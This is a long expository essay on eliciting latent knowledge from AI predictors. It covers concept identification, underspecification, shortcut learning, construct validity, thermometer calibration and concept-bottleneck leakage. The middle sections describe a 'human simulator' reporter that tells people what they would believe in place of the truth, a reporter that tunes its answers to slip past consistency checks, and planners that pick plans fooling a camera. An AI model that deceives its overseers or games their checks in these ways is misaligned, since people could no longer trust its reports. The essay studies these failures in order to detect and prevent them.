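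Engineers also can't keep shrinking the predictor until the translator is the simpler option, because a predictor that is too weak has no concept of the diamond to translate. Under the original guesses, the translator is simpler only when the predictor has fewer than 48,000 variables. If a predictor needs 60,000 variables to keep track of the diamond separately from its picture, every predictor that has the concept is already too large, and engineers have no suitable predictor to start with. If 5,000 variables are enough, any predictor with between 5,000 and 48,000 will do. The argument from simplicity doesn't guarantee that such a range exists.

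### Cells and objects

The Game of Life example in Christiano and colleagues' appendix shows what the two costs consist of. Its inhabitants, who see only counts of live cells, recognise seven kinds of object. Two of these, "active" and "stable", are catch-all categories for confusing patterns. The other five, A to E, each have a size and a behaviour. For example, A has size 4 and keeps still, and D has size 5 and moves diagonally. The inhabitants also believe that colliding objects become active, and that an active object emits a D on 2% of steps and an E on 0.1%.

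Suppose somebody asks how likely it is that there is a D at a certain place and time. The predictor has a probability for each possible history of the grid. The intended translator uses a function called convert_pattern to turn "D" into a pattern of cells, then adds up the probabilities of the histories with that pattern at that place and time. The human simulator reduces each history to the counts that an inhabitant would see, then uses a function called human_inference to work out what objects an inhabitant would think had produced them. Christiano and colleagues assume that all the other steps add little complexity, so the comparison is between convert_pattern, which has to store the cell patterns, and human_inference, which has to store the inhabitants' table of behaviours.

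With the sizes in that table, translation seems to take fewer bits. A to E match patterns that enthusiasts call the block, blinker, beacon, glider and heavyweight spaceship. The rectangles that hold them contain 4, 3, 16, 9 and 35 cells, so at one bit per cell all five patterns take 67 bits. If each of the table's seven rows takes 30 bits (an invented figure), the table takes 210. If objects with the same behaviours were ten times as long and ten times as wide, the patterns would take 6,700 bits, while the table would need only slightly longer numbers.

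Very large patterns can behave simply. In 2006 Brice Due designed the OTCA metapixel, an arrangement of 2,048 by 2,048 cells that acts as one cell of the Game of Life. An observer who saw only metapixels could predict everything they saw with the game's own few rules. A translator that starts from the ordinary cells needs the layout of more than four million of them. Much of that layout repeats, so its shortest description is far shorter than four million bits but still much longer than the rules.

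The cell-based predictor has only a few short rules, yet over 100 steps of a 1,000 by 1,000 block it computes 100 million cell values. Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor can be both simple to describe and enormous only if it reuses the same parameters. An engineer who measured weakness by counting parameters would therefore think this predictor ideal for a base step, even though translating it may take more computation than simulating an inhabitant. The Alignment Research Center also mentions a predictor that models gliders directly. It would need more rules, one set for each kind of object, but its reporter could match one list of objects to another. Translating it takes little computation because its parts match the inhabitants' parts, and an engineer couldn't detect that match from the predictor's size or the length of its rules.

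A translator could also search for whatever pattern of five cells travels diagonally, instead of storing a list of the cells of D. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar strategy among the ones they were most excited about in 2021. The reporter would contain a few facts about diamonds (they are rare, hard and sparkly, and come from the Earth's mantle) and search the predictor for something that fits. A few facts may fit too many things. For example, "four cells, keeps still" fits the block, but it also fits the tub, a ring of four cells that touch only at their corners. Christiano and colleagues see the main difficulty as specifying the search so that it excludes the human simulator. The simulator's answers about diamonds also fit the facts, because it computes them from what people believe about diamonds.

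### Would people recognise the right correspondence?

If people could recognise a correct translation when they saw one, the AI's training wouldn't need to favour it. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to aliens who simulate our universe giving us the simulation's code, a computer to run it on, and a program that turns it into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out those rules from the inside. If we could run the code and see ourselves on the screen, we might match its parts to everyday things in a few years. Once we found the true correspondence, it might "click into place" and be obviously right.

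Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with this hope. They want a description of how people would recognise a correct correspondence for any model they might receive. This procedure is meant to give grounds for believing that a team with enough time would succeed, and perhaps to define a training objective for reporters. They don't expect anyone to have time to carry it out.

The demand is reasonable, because wrong interpretations can feel right too. The Phaistos Disc, a clay disc from Bronze Age Crete with about 240 stamped signs, has many proposed decipherments that contradict one another, and each convinced at least the person who proposed it. Michael Ventris's decipherment of Linear B, another Cretan script, won wide acceptance because it matched evidence that neither he nor his readers could influence. In 1953, the year after Ventris announced it, Carl Blegen applied Ventris's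 sign values to a newly excavated tablet, and they spelled the Greek word for "tripods" beside a drawing of tripods.

The nearest thing to a procedure in Christiano and colleagues' report is an approach that they call promising but vague. It looks at why a reporter's answers are consistent with what people know, for instance that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes is nearly always still there after 11. Let K be the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the parts of the two models that refer to the same things, and let E be the explanation that people find for the consistency. They should believe K if the ratio

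P(E | K) / P(E | random reporter)

is large enough to outweigh how improbable K was at the start. To take invented numbers again, suppose that one candidate reporter in a billion is correct, and that a random reporter has an even chance of satisfying each of 40 independent relationships. A reporter that satisfies all 40 has a ratio of 2^40, about a trillion, so the odds that it is correct are about a thousand to one.

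But unlike a random reporter, a human simulator satisfies all 40 relationships, because its computation searches for the story that people would find most consistent. Christiano and colleagues hope that people could see this search by examining the reporter, which would explain the consistency without K. This is more plausible when the reporter and the predictor are both small, but it requires people to understand two learned systems instead of one.

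Another of their proposals needs only the answers. Suppose that some innocuous-looking property of the vault's actions, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, helps to corrupt the camera. When this property is present, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance, so the camera will show a diamond about half the time. People notice the property but think it unimportant, and would give each event a 1% chance. A person who then sees a diamond on camera concludes that one of the two events must have happened, and almost certainly not both. A human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a successful defence in about 25%, but both together in well under 1%. Independent events at those rates would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%,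 with no sign that either event makes the other less likely.

This test doesn't require a predictor with more knowledge than people have. A simulator's answers show a distorted correlation whenever the predictor's estimate of how often the camera will show a diamond differs from people's estimate. If the predictor's estimate is lower, the two events coincide too often instead of too rarely. The test could therefore also expose a simulator attached to a weak predictor that forecasts badly.

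A more elaborate bad reporter could adjust its answers to remove the correlation. It would need to work out in which direction people are wrong, and the way that takes the least computation may be to use an intermediate model slightly better than a person's. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the intermediate model is twice the size of the person's and the predictor is a trillion times the size, so the adjustment takes almost no computation compared with honest translation. A small predictor may not be much larger than the intermediate model. This is probably the best reason to think that the base step is easier than the general problem, because the tricks that defeat consistency checks are worthwhile only when honest translation takes much more computation. This is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't provide a recognition procedure, since it assumes that people have thought of the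 right checks.

### Can a finite set of examples fix a concept?

However people carry out the base step, they will have checked a finite number of cases and will want to rely on the reporter in others. The response to the ELK report that set two guarantees, no false yes and at least one yes outside the easy set, contains an argument that no automated method can meet both. It starts by supposing that such a method exists:

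1. People label the easy set, and the method finds a reporter that correctly answers yes to at least one new case.
2. Since the reporter never gives a false yes, people can safely add its new yes cases to the labelled data.
3. They train another predictor, perhaps with different sensors, and apply the method to the larger set. They keep every reporter they find and accept a yes from any of them.
4. If they can always find a suitable predictor while unanswered cases remain, the process has no place to stop until it has answered every case correctly.

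A method that generalizes a little would then generalize without limit, even to situations so unfamiliar that people would have to revise their concepts. How they revise them depends on their purposes. In the response's example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots, and then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without the local licence. The organisers could have extended their categories in several ways that fitted the facts, and they chose according to what they needed the categories for. A method would need information about people's purposes either to extend concepts correctly without limit or to stop at the right point, but the training labels record only plain facts, such as where a diamond is. The response concludes that such a method is probably impossible, though it presents no formal proof.

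Readers of the response found several weak points. One is that a process can keep improving forever and still never solve some cases. For example, an essay classifier might learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. Each round solves a few new cases, but no number of rounds helps with a different kind of essay. The response acknowledges that it hasn't shown its process converges on the right answer to every case. It might need a stronger guarantee, such as that each round solves some fixed share of the remaining cases. Another reader objected to the assumption that a suitable predictor is always available, which step 4 mostly depends on.

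Each repetition also adds another chance of a mistake. One reader imagined a vault with 20 on/off actuators, which have about a million possible settings, half of them safe. If the method adds one setting at a time and is wrong about one in 1,024, its chance of labelling every safe setting correctly is about 1 in 10^223. The proposed remedy was to combine several reporters that use different sensors, but reporters trained on the same labels could all be wrong about the same case.

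Others objected that no procedure can get more information out of the labels than they contain. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would learn everything from the original labels at once, so feeding a method its own conclusions adds no information. This is correct, but the repeated rounds might just be a slow way of computing what the labels already imply, and the objection doesn't settle how much they imply. A more direct version of the objection is that two possible worlds can agree on every labelled case and disagree about a new one. The reply was that the same argument would rule out learning to tell cats from dogs, which classifiers manage even though any set of labelled pictures also fits some other distinction.

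Even a repaired version of the argument would leave the base step possible. It would rule out getting the first reporter by an automated method that works from labels alone, where people label the easy cases and leave the rest to an algorithm. But the response leaves open the possibility that people could come to understand a model piece by piece, and they have the best chance of doing so with a small model.

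One contribution to the discussion draws a comparison with how people learn concepts from each other. A person often grasps someone else's concept after a handful of examples, and the teacher can see this and trust them with the concept from then on. But its author also notes that this is hardly a "black box" process. The teacher can ask about an odd case and hear the reasons for the answer. More importantly, the learner already has the same senses as the teacher and much the same interest in solid objects, so two people who have agreed about fifty diamonds don't need to check that neither would count a photograph as one. A predictor trained only on undisturbed footage would make that mistake, even though it could agree with them about all fifty diamonds.

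## What can a record of correct behaviour establish?

Fifty agreements about diamonds are a short record of correct behaviour, and people rely on such records all the time. A cook trusts a meat thermometer without knowing what is inside it, and a manager trusts a colleague whose past estimates were right. A weaker predictor seems well suited to this kind of trust because it works where people can check it and where a mistake does little harm. After each forecast, they can open the test vault, see whether the diamond is there and keep count of the errors.

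A record of the predictor's forecasts shows how well it forecasts, but it doesn't involve the labels people give its variables. To check whether the variable u is correctly labelled "the diamond is in the room", people have to compare u itself with what they find in the vault.

### The error bound

Suppose people check u in n cases and find no errors, and suppose their own verdicts are right. If u is wrong with probability p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

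(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without ever seeing a particular complication. Fifty clean checks give a bound of about 6%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

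If the checks aren't independent, n is smaller than the number of checks. Suppose the 3,000 checks are video frames from 30 visits to the vault, and u is either right or wrong for a whole visit. Then n is 30, and the bound is about 10%.

The bound also applies only to cases drawn from the same distribution as the checks. Suppose somebody tampers with the camera in 1 situation out of 10,000, and u is wrong every time this happens and right otherwise. A random sample of 3,000 situations has a 74% chance of containing no tampering. In that case the record is clean, and the bound of 0.1% is correct, since the overall error rate is 0.01%. But u fails in every case the vault's owner is worried about. To get a bound of 0.1% on the error rate when there is tampering, people would need to check 3,000 cases of tampering. That would take about 30 million random checks, unless they staged the tampering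 themselves.

A planner makes this worse because it chooses plans that score well, and plans that fool u score well. Suppose it considers a million plans, of which 100 fool u. A random choice among all the plans would fool u once in 10,000 times. But if only 20 plans that really protect the diamond score as high as those 100, a random choice among the top 120 would fool u five times out of six.

### Equal records, different models

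Even a perfect record can leave a model's internal variables undetermined. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which the variables already have the right names. A standard epidemic model has two parameters, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference but not β or D individually.

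To put numbers on it, take β = 1.3 per day with D = 1 day, and β = 0.35 per day with D = 20 days. Both pairs give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so they fit the early infections equally well. According to the model's equations, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD.

In a city of a million people, the first pair predicts a peak of about 29,000 infected people and the second a peak of about 579,000. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the same model they were fitting, so the model had the right form. The fitted values depended on the starting value of D in training.

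D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random numbers used in training. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier, by repeating only its last stage of training. All the networks learned to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. They then tested the networks on damaged copies of the photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

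| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but on pixelated ones their accuracy varied about 24 times as much. Accuracy on ordinary images was little help in predicting which copies would do better on the damaged ones. BiT was more accurate on every test, yet its versions varied more than the copies of ResNet-50 did when the contrast changed. Even on ordinary images, where their accuracy was nearly equal, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of the pictures on average, and on ObjectNet they disagreed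 on 51%.

The same thing happened with a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions and tested them on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. The versions' accuracy varied more on these pictures than on the standard test. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar types of camera, but their reliability differed markedly for the new one. People who check u through one camera could easily have the same problem after they replace that camera.

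These results are from 2020, and we can infer little about current systems from the accuracies. They are still relevant here because the first predictor in a sequence may be as small as these networks. Although two networks that behave differently must compute something different, networks that pass every stress test may still have different variables inside.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Underspecification means that training doesn't favour the intended solution over its rivals, but sometimes training does favour a rival. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse on the training data. In the vault example, the human simulator and the direct translator score equally well when the labels are correct, but the simulator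 scores better when the labels contain mistakes.

A shortcut is an unintended cue that works on the training data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined classifiers like those that had recently seemed to detect COVID-19 very accurately. They built their training set in the usual way. The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 X-rays of patients without it came from one American hospital. So anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the disease.

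The classifiers did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained classifiers on the Spanish X-rays, where the positive and negative images came from the same region, and found a similar drop when they tested these on the first set. They also tried two simpler kinds of model, including a logistic regression on ready-made image features, and the drop was no smaller. This is evidence against the idea that a weaker predictor will avoid shortcuts because it is weaker.

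To find out what the classifiers were using, the team altered the images. Radiographers put a small marker on an X-ray to show which side of the body is left or right, and the markers looked different in the two sources. When the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the classifier's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image (13.85 in log odds) and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one (5.63 in log odds). Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This result comes from a single pair of images, but moving a patient's shoulders to the top of another image also raised the odds, by a factor of about 700.

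Some of the evidence pointed to the lungs, so the classifiers' output probably mixed signs of disease with signs of which hospital the picture came from. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the classifiers' performance.

Testing in a new hospital also wouldn't catch every shortcut. The team found that similar networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction the X-ray was taken from in both sets of images. If more men than women in both places had COVID-19, a classifier could use sex as a cue and do well in both. Similarly, if u were tested in a second vault with the same type of camera, it could appear to mean "the diamond is in the room" when it really means "diamond on screen".

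### How a measure earns its name

Psychologists face this problem when they test for anxiety. They can't observe anxiety directly, and no single observation settles how anxious someone is. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to justify the claim that such a test measures anxiety. They call an unobservable attribute like anxiety a construct. Its meaning comes from a "nomological network", a system of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

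Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough if the only aim is to predict sweating. It doesn't settle whether the test measures a tendency to be anxious, because a critic can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl therefore imagine further results, in which the score correlates 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety, but not ambition, would explain this pattern. Even so, they say that people adopt a construct without ever showing it to be correct.

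People could build a network of this kind for u. It could include the scale under the pedestal, visitors' reports, and the result of touching the stone with a heat probe, which would help tell diamond from glass because diamond conducts heat far better. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different things than to many similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit all of the varied results. A thousand more frames from the same camera would therefore add almost nothing.

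A perfect match can count against a measure. Cronbach and Meehl say that an item in an intelligence test for schoolchildren would be suspect if it correlated 0.95 with age, because intelligence and age are different. Similarly, suppose a weak predictor's forecasts show that it is wrong about the diamond in 2% of cases. If u carries the predictor's own view, 3,000 checks should turn up about 60 errors. A record with no errors would suggest that whoever reads u is getting the answers from somewhere else, such as the true video.

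Cronbach and Meehl consider three explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was poor. With a weak predictor, it is also possible that u means what people think it means and the predictor is mistaken. The predictor's forecast of the scale reading after a theft would help show whether it has a false belief or people have mislabelled u.

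According to Cronbach and Meehl, coaching that raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test shows that the test is a poor measure only if their schoolwork doesn't improve too. A planner that searches for actions with a high value of u is a severe form of coaching. People can test u by letting the planner search in a harmless vault and then checking the pedestal.

The method has no clear pass mark. *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) argues that the criteria a measure must meet are unclear, and that even a replicable result may mislead if the measure behind it lacks construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl themselves wanted a statement of how valid a test is for a given purpose, rather than a verdict of valid or invalid.

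### Calibration before there was a trusted thermometer

The cook can trust the kitchen thermometer without doing any of this because other people did the work long ago. *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) explains how scientists tested thermometers without relying on ones they already trusted. A mercury thermometer shows the volume of the mercury, V, and people need the law V = f(T) to convert that into the temperature, T. But to test the law they have to know T, which is what the thermometer was supposed to measure.

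*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU notes on the book of the same name, gives readings for thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three agree at 0°C and 100°C, where their makers calibrated them. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one 26°C. A record of perfect agreement at the two fixed points would not show which of them, if any, was right in between.

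The fixed points were uncertain too. NYU's notes describe experiments from 1772 in which Jean-André De Luc found that water in a glass flask boiled steadily at 101.9°C. After he removed the dissolved air, it boiled steadily in an oil bath at 140°C. So scientists had to improve their standard while using it to judge their instruments.

People first judged temperature by touch. Mercury expanded when things felt hotter, which gave them an initial reason to think it could measure temperature. Then they found that different observers got the same readings, and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of particles, accounted for the expansion. By then people trusted the thermometer more than the sense of touch that had been their original standard. Cronbach and Meehl use this history as an example of what they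 call a bootstraps effect.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault added a test that needed very little theory. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Regnault preferred air thermometers because they agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities.

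Chang calls such gradual mutual correction "epistemic iteration". As The HPS Podcast describes it, inquiry begins from an imperfect position and uses its own results to correct that position. This is an attractive model for the base step because people don't need a perfect standard to begin. They could start with what they see on camera, find a variable that roughly agrees, and check both against the scale and the heat probe. If the variable agreed with those instruments better than the camera did, they could begin to trust the variable over their own eyes.

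### Does a learned variable behave like a thermometer?

Engineers can run a version of Regnault's test by training the same predictor 50 times with different random numbers and checking whether the 50 versions of u agree under new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues did this with whole classifiers, and the copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on pixelated images. But agreement would prove little, because if the training data contain an easy shortcut, all 50 predictors may learn it, just as 50 water-filled thermometers would agree on the wrong temperature.

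Mercury, alcohol and air expand for different physical reasons, so a regularity that appears in all of them is probably due to temperature. Predictors trained on the same footage aren't independent in this way. They also lack a simple law that limits where they can go wrong. A thermometer's reading depends on a few physical quantities and usually changes smoothly with them, whereas a neural network's output may depend on thousands of features, including a marker in the corner of an X-ray that nobody thought to vary.

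*My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation*, a forum post that praises Chang's book, warns that the people who worked on thermometry had most of the big regularities available. The story therefore doesn't teach readers how to search for missing ones. Diamonds have many such regularities, since they have weight, stay where people leave them, and scratch glass. A first predictor should deal with objects like these. People would have a much weaker network of regularities for a variable labelled "the guard is loyal".

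Thermometry and the vault also differ in how errors come to light. Chang, in a passage that NYU quotes, says that coherentism, the view that beliefs support one another without any foundation, shows its real potential as a philosophy of progress rather than of justification. Thermometry could progress through mistakes because a bad thermometer's readings kept differing from those of other instruments. The vault's owner needs some justification before relying on u, and a theft that no instrument detects leaves no discrepancy to learn from. Iteration can therefore improve the label on u only for the kinds of error that somebody eventually notices.

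### Which checks add most

A check is useful to the extent that rival readings of u predict different results. In undisturbed footage, "diamond in the room" and "diamond on screen" predict the same answers, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for each case and still 1 after 3,000 cases. But if, in a staged case, u gives a value that had a 98% chance under the first reading and a 2% chance under the second, that one case favours the first reading by 49 to 1.

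| Staged case | "Diamond in the room" | "Diamond on screen" | "What a viewer of the video would believe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone visibly carries the diamond away | No | No | No |
| The lights go out for a minute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone secretly removes the diamond and puts a photograph of it over the lens | No | Yes | Yes |

Turning the lights off is easy and separates the second reading from the others, but only the secret switch separates the first from the third. The people who stage the switch know what happened, so they can judge u correctly even though a viewer could not. Repeating the trick 100 times gives much less evidence than 100 separate factors of 49, because a predictor could learn to recognise that particular photograph, so it is better to vary the trick. A variable that passes might still represent what the people staging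 the tests would believe, in which case it would fail on tricks that fooled them too.

An independent measurement helps most when the predictor has not learned to forecast it. This conflicts with the advice to train a weak predictor on scale readings and visitors' reports. Once the training data include scale readings, a variable for "heavy bright object on the pedestal" can match them without meaning "diamond". Engineers who have a scale, a heat probe and a jeweller could train on the scale and keep the other two for testing. If u fails those tests and they then add the probe readings to the training data, they need a new instrument before they can test it again.

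## Can training on human labels fix what a variable means?

If u fails its tests, engineers can reserve a variable for "the diamond is in the room" before training starts, instead of searching the predictor for a better one. They then collect concept labels, which are human annotations of the value that variable should take in each example, and penalise the model whenever the variable's value differs from the label.

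### A layer of labelled concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained image classifiers in this way in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Each model has two parts. The first, g, takes an input x, such as a knee X-ray, and computes a number for each concept that people have chosen, such as joint space narrowing or the presence of bone spurs. The second, f, uses only those numbers to compute the output y, such as the severity of the arthritis. Each training example consists of an input, its concept labels c and the correct output. After training, people don't have to supply concept labels, because g predicts them.

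There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to match the concept labels while f learns to compute y from the true labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise, over all the training examples,

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j),

where L_Y measures the error in the output, L_C measures the error in one concept, and λ sets how heavily concept errors weigh. With λ at zero, the result is an ordinary network whose variables have no assigned meanings.

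Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays, with 10 concepts that radiologists graded, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The knee errors are root-mean-square errors, and the bird errors are the share of wrong answers.

| Training | Arthritis grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
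| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept variables, so the team measured its concept errors with linear probes, simple formulas fitted afterwards to estimate each concept from the activity of the neurons. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees, but it did on birds, and in this sense such a predictor may be weaker than an unrestricted one. An error rate of 3.4% over 112 concepts still means about four wrong concepts per photograph.

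People can change a concept and see how the model's output changes. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur can overwrite that variable, and f recomputes the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated an expert correcting some of the model's concept mistakes, its accuracy improved substantially. This works because f computes the grade only from the concept variables. If engineers add a direct route from the image to the output, people can no longer isolate the effect of one concept.

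That restriction would be hard to keep in a video predictor. To forecast a picture through a bottleneck, the predictor would need a labelled concept for everything that affects the picture, including shadows and dust. Engineers would have to accept poor forecasts or add the direct route, and with the direct route the forecast might not depend on u at all.

### What else a concept variable can carry

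The bottleneck makes all the information pass through the concept variables, but those variables can also carry information that isn't in their labels, which researchers call leakage. This can happen because a concept label is often 0 or 1, whereas the variable is a number such as 0.83, which has room for other information. In the earlier example of the white figure on a black background, the figure's position leaked into the variables for its shape and size.

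Suppose u is 0.9 when the diamond is in the room with the lights on, and 0.7 when it is there with the lights off. Rounding u to "yes" or "no" gives the correct answer every time. But if the rest of the predictor has learned to predict the picture's brightness from u, forcing u from 0.7 to 0.9 makes the predicted picture brighter, although nothing about the diamond has changed.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the task as deciding whether a digit was odd or even, with only two concepts active, C_3 and C_4, for the digits 3 and 4. If all ten digits are equally common, a model that uses only whether the digit is a 3, a 4 or neither can be right at most 60% of the time, because it recognises a fifth of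 the images and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. The variables' exact values carry more information. A 9 might get 0.2 on the variable for "4", because it looks a little like one, while a 0 gets 0.01, and f can learn that 0.2 usually means "odd". In effect, g projects the image onto a few directions, which preserves some of the image's structure.

Rounding the concept variables to 0 or 1 may not stop them from leaking extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts, which mean nothing to anyone, captured more about the digits than one might expect. Training the variables to be uncorrelated didn't fully prevent leakage either. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the finding about random concepts. If a network represents each image by d numbers, and a linear rule can separate the classes, then a number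 of random concepts proportional to d is enough, with high probability, to keep the classes separable. This is because d random weighted sums of d unknowns generally determine all the unknowns. So a bottleneck model's accurate outputs are no evidence that its concepts mean anything. The paper proposes splitting the classification into a tree of m smaller decisions, each with its own concepts, which multiplies the number of random concepts needed by m.

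Leakage also depends on how the model is trained. In independent training, f learns from the true labels, which contain no leaked information, so it never learns to use the extra information. In joint training, reducing the output error can push extra information into the concept variables. In Koh and colleagues' experiment with birds, the species error was about four percentage points lower with joint training than with independent training, and the concept error was slightly lower too. Leakage might explain part of the improvement in species error, and the concept errors wouldn't reveal it.

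Researchers have therefore looked for direct measures. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses one called concept-task leakage:

CTL_j = max(0, [I(ĉ_j; y) − I(c_j; y)] / H(y)).

Here ĉ_j is the model's value for concept j, c_j is the true value, I is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the number of bits needed to specify the output. The score is positive when the model's value gives more information about the output than the true value does. A second measure makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concept-task leakage for four designs, each from a single training run. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and a version that represents concepts by probability distributions scored 0.108. One design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the output from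 the image and ignores its concepts.

That last result suggests caution about low scores, and so does the formula, because it compares amounts of information, not contents. If "diamond on screen" is exactly as informative about the output as "the diamond is in the room", a variable that tracks the picture has no measured leakage.

*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by replacing f with another version of it. If g and f rely on a code that the other version hasn't learned, accuracy should drop. Training g with several versions of f at once reduced leakage and improved accuracy. On artificial data, leakage was very likely without proper supervision of the concepts, while on the bird photographs most concepts were reliable.

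### Right outputs from wrong concepts

A leaky variable may still have roughly the right meaning. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies a worse failure, the reasoning shortcut, in which a model gives the right outputs from concepts with the wrong meanings. In the paper's setting, a network reads concepts from an image, and a rule people wrote in advance computes the output from those concepts. Usually only the outputs have labels.

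The smallest example has two images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. The rule is XOR, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

| True bits | Network's reading | XOR of the reading | True XOR | AND of the reading | True AND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
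| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a model learns both bits with 0 and 1 reversed, its XOR is still right in every row, because reversing both bits doesn't change whether they differ. More XOR labels would therefore not expose the reversal. But if engineers use the same concepts to compute AND, which gives 1 only when both bits are 1, half the rows come out wrong.

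Marconato and colleagues describe a more dangerous case of the same kind. A car must stop if the light is red or if there are pedestrians on the road. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop whenever it should, so even a training set that covers every situation would not expose the mistake. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could fail to stop for pedestrians.

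They also give a formula for the number of readings that fit the output labels. Let g now stand for the true concepts in an image, let β be the rule that computes the output, and let α be a map from the true concepts to the network's reading. When the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the output, the number of perfect readings is the number of maps α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data.

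One of these maps is the intended reading, and all the others are shortcuts. If the network processes each bit separately, there are two maps for XOR, the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1. If it processes both images together, it can treat each of the four rows of the truth table differently. Each row has two pairs of bits that give the right XOR, so there are 2^4 = 16 maps.

When the network reads the bits separately, one concept label is enough to rule out the swap. If someone labels a single image of a 0 as "0", the swapped reading gets it wrong and only the intended reading is left. But when the network reads both images together, labelling both bits in one row settles only that row, which leaves eight possible maps.

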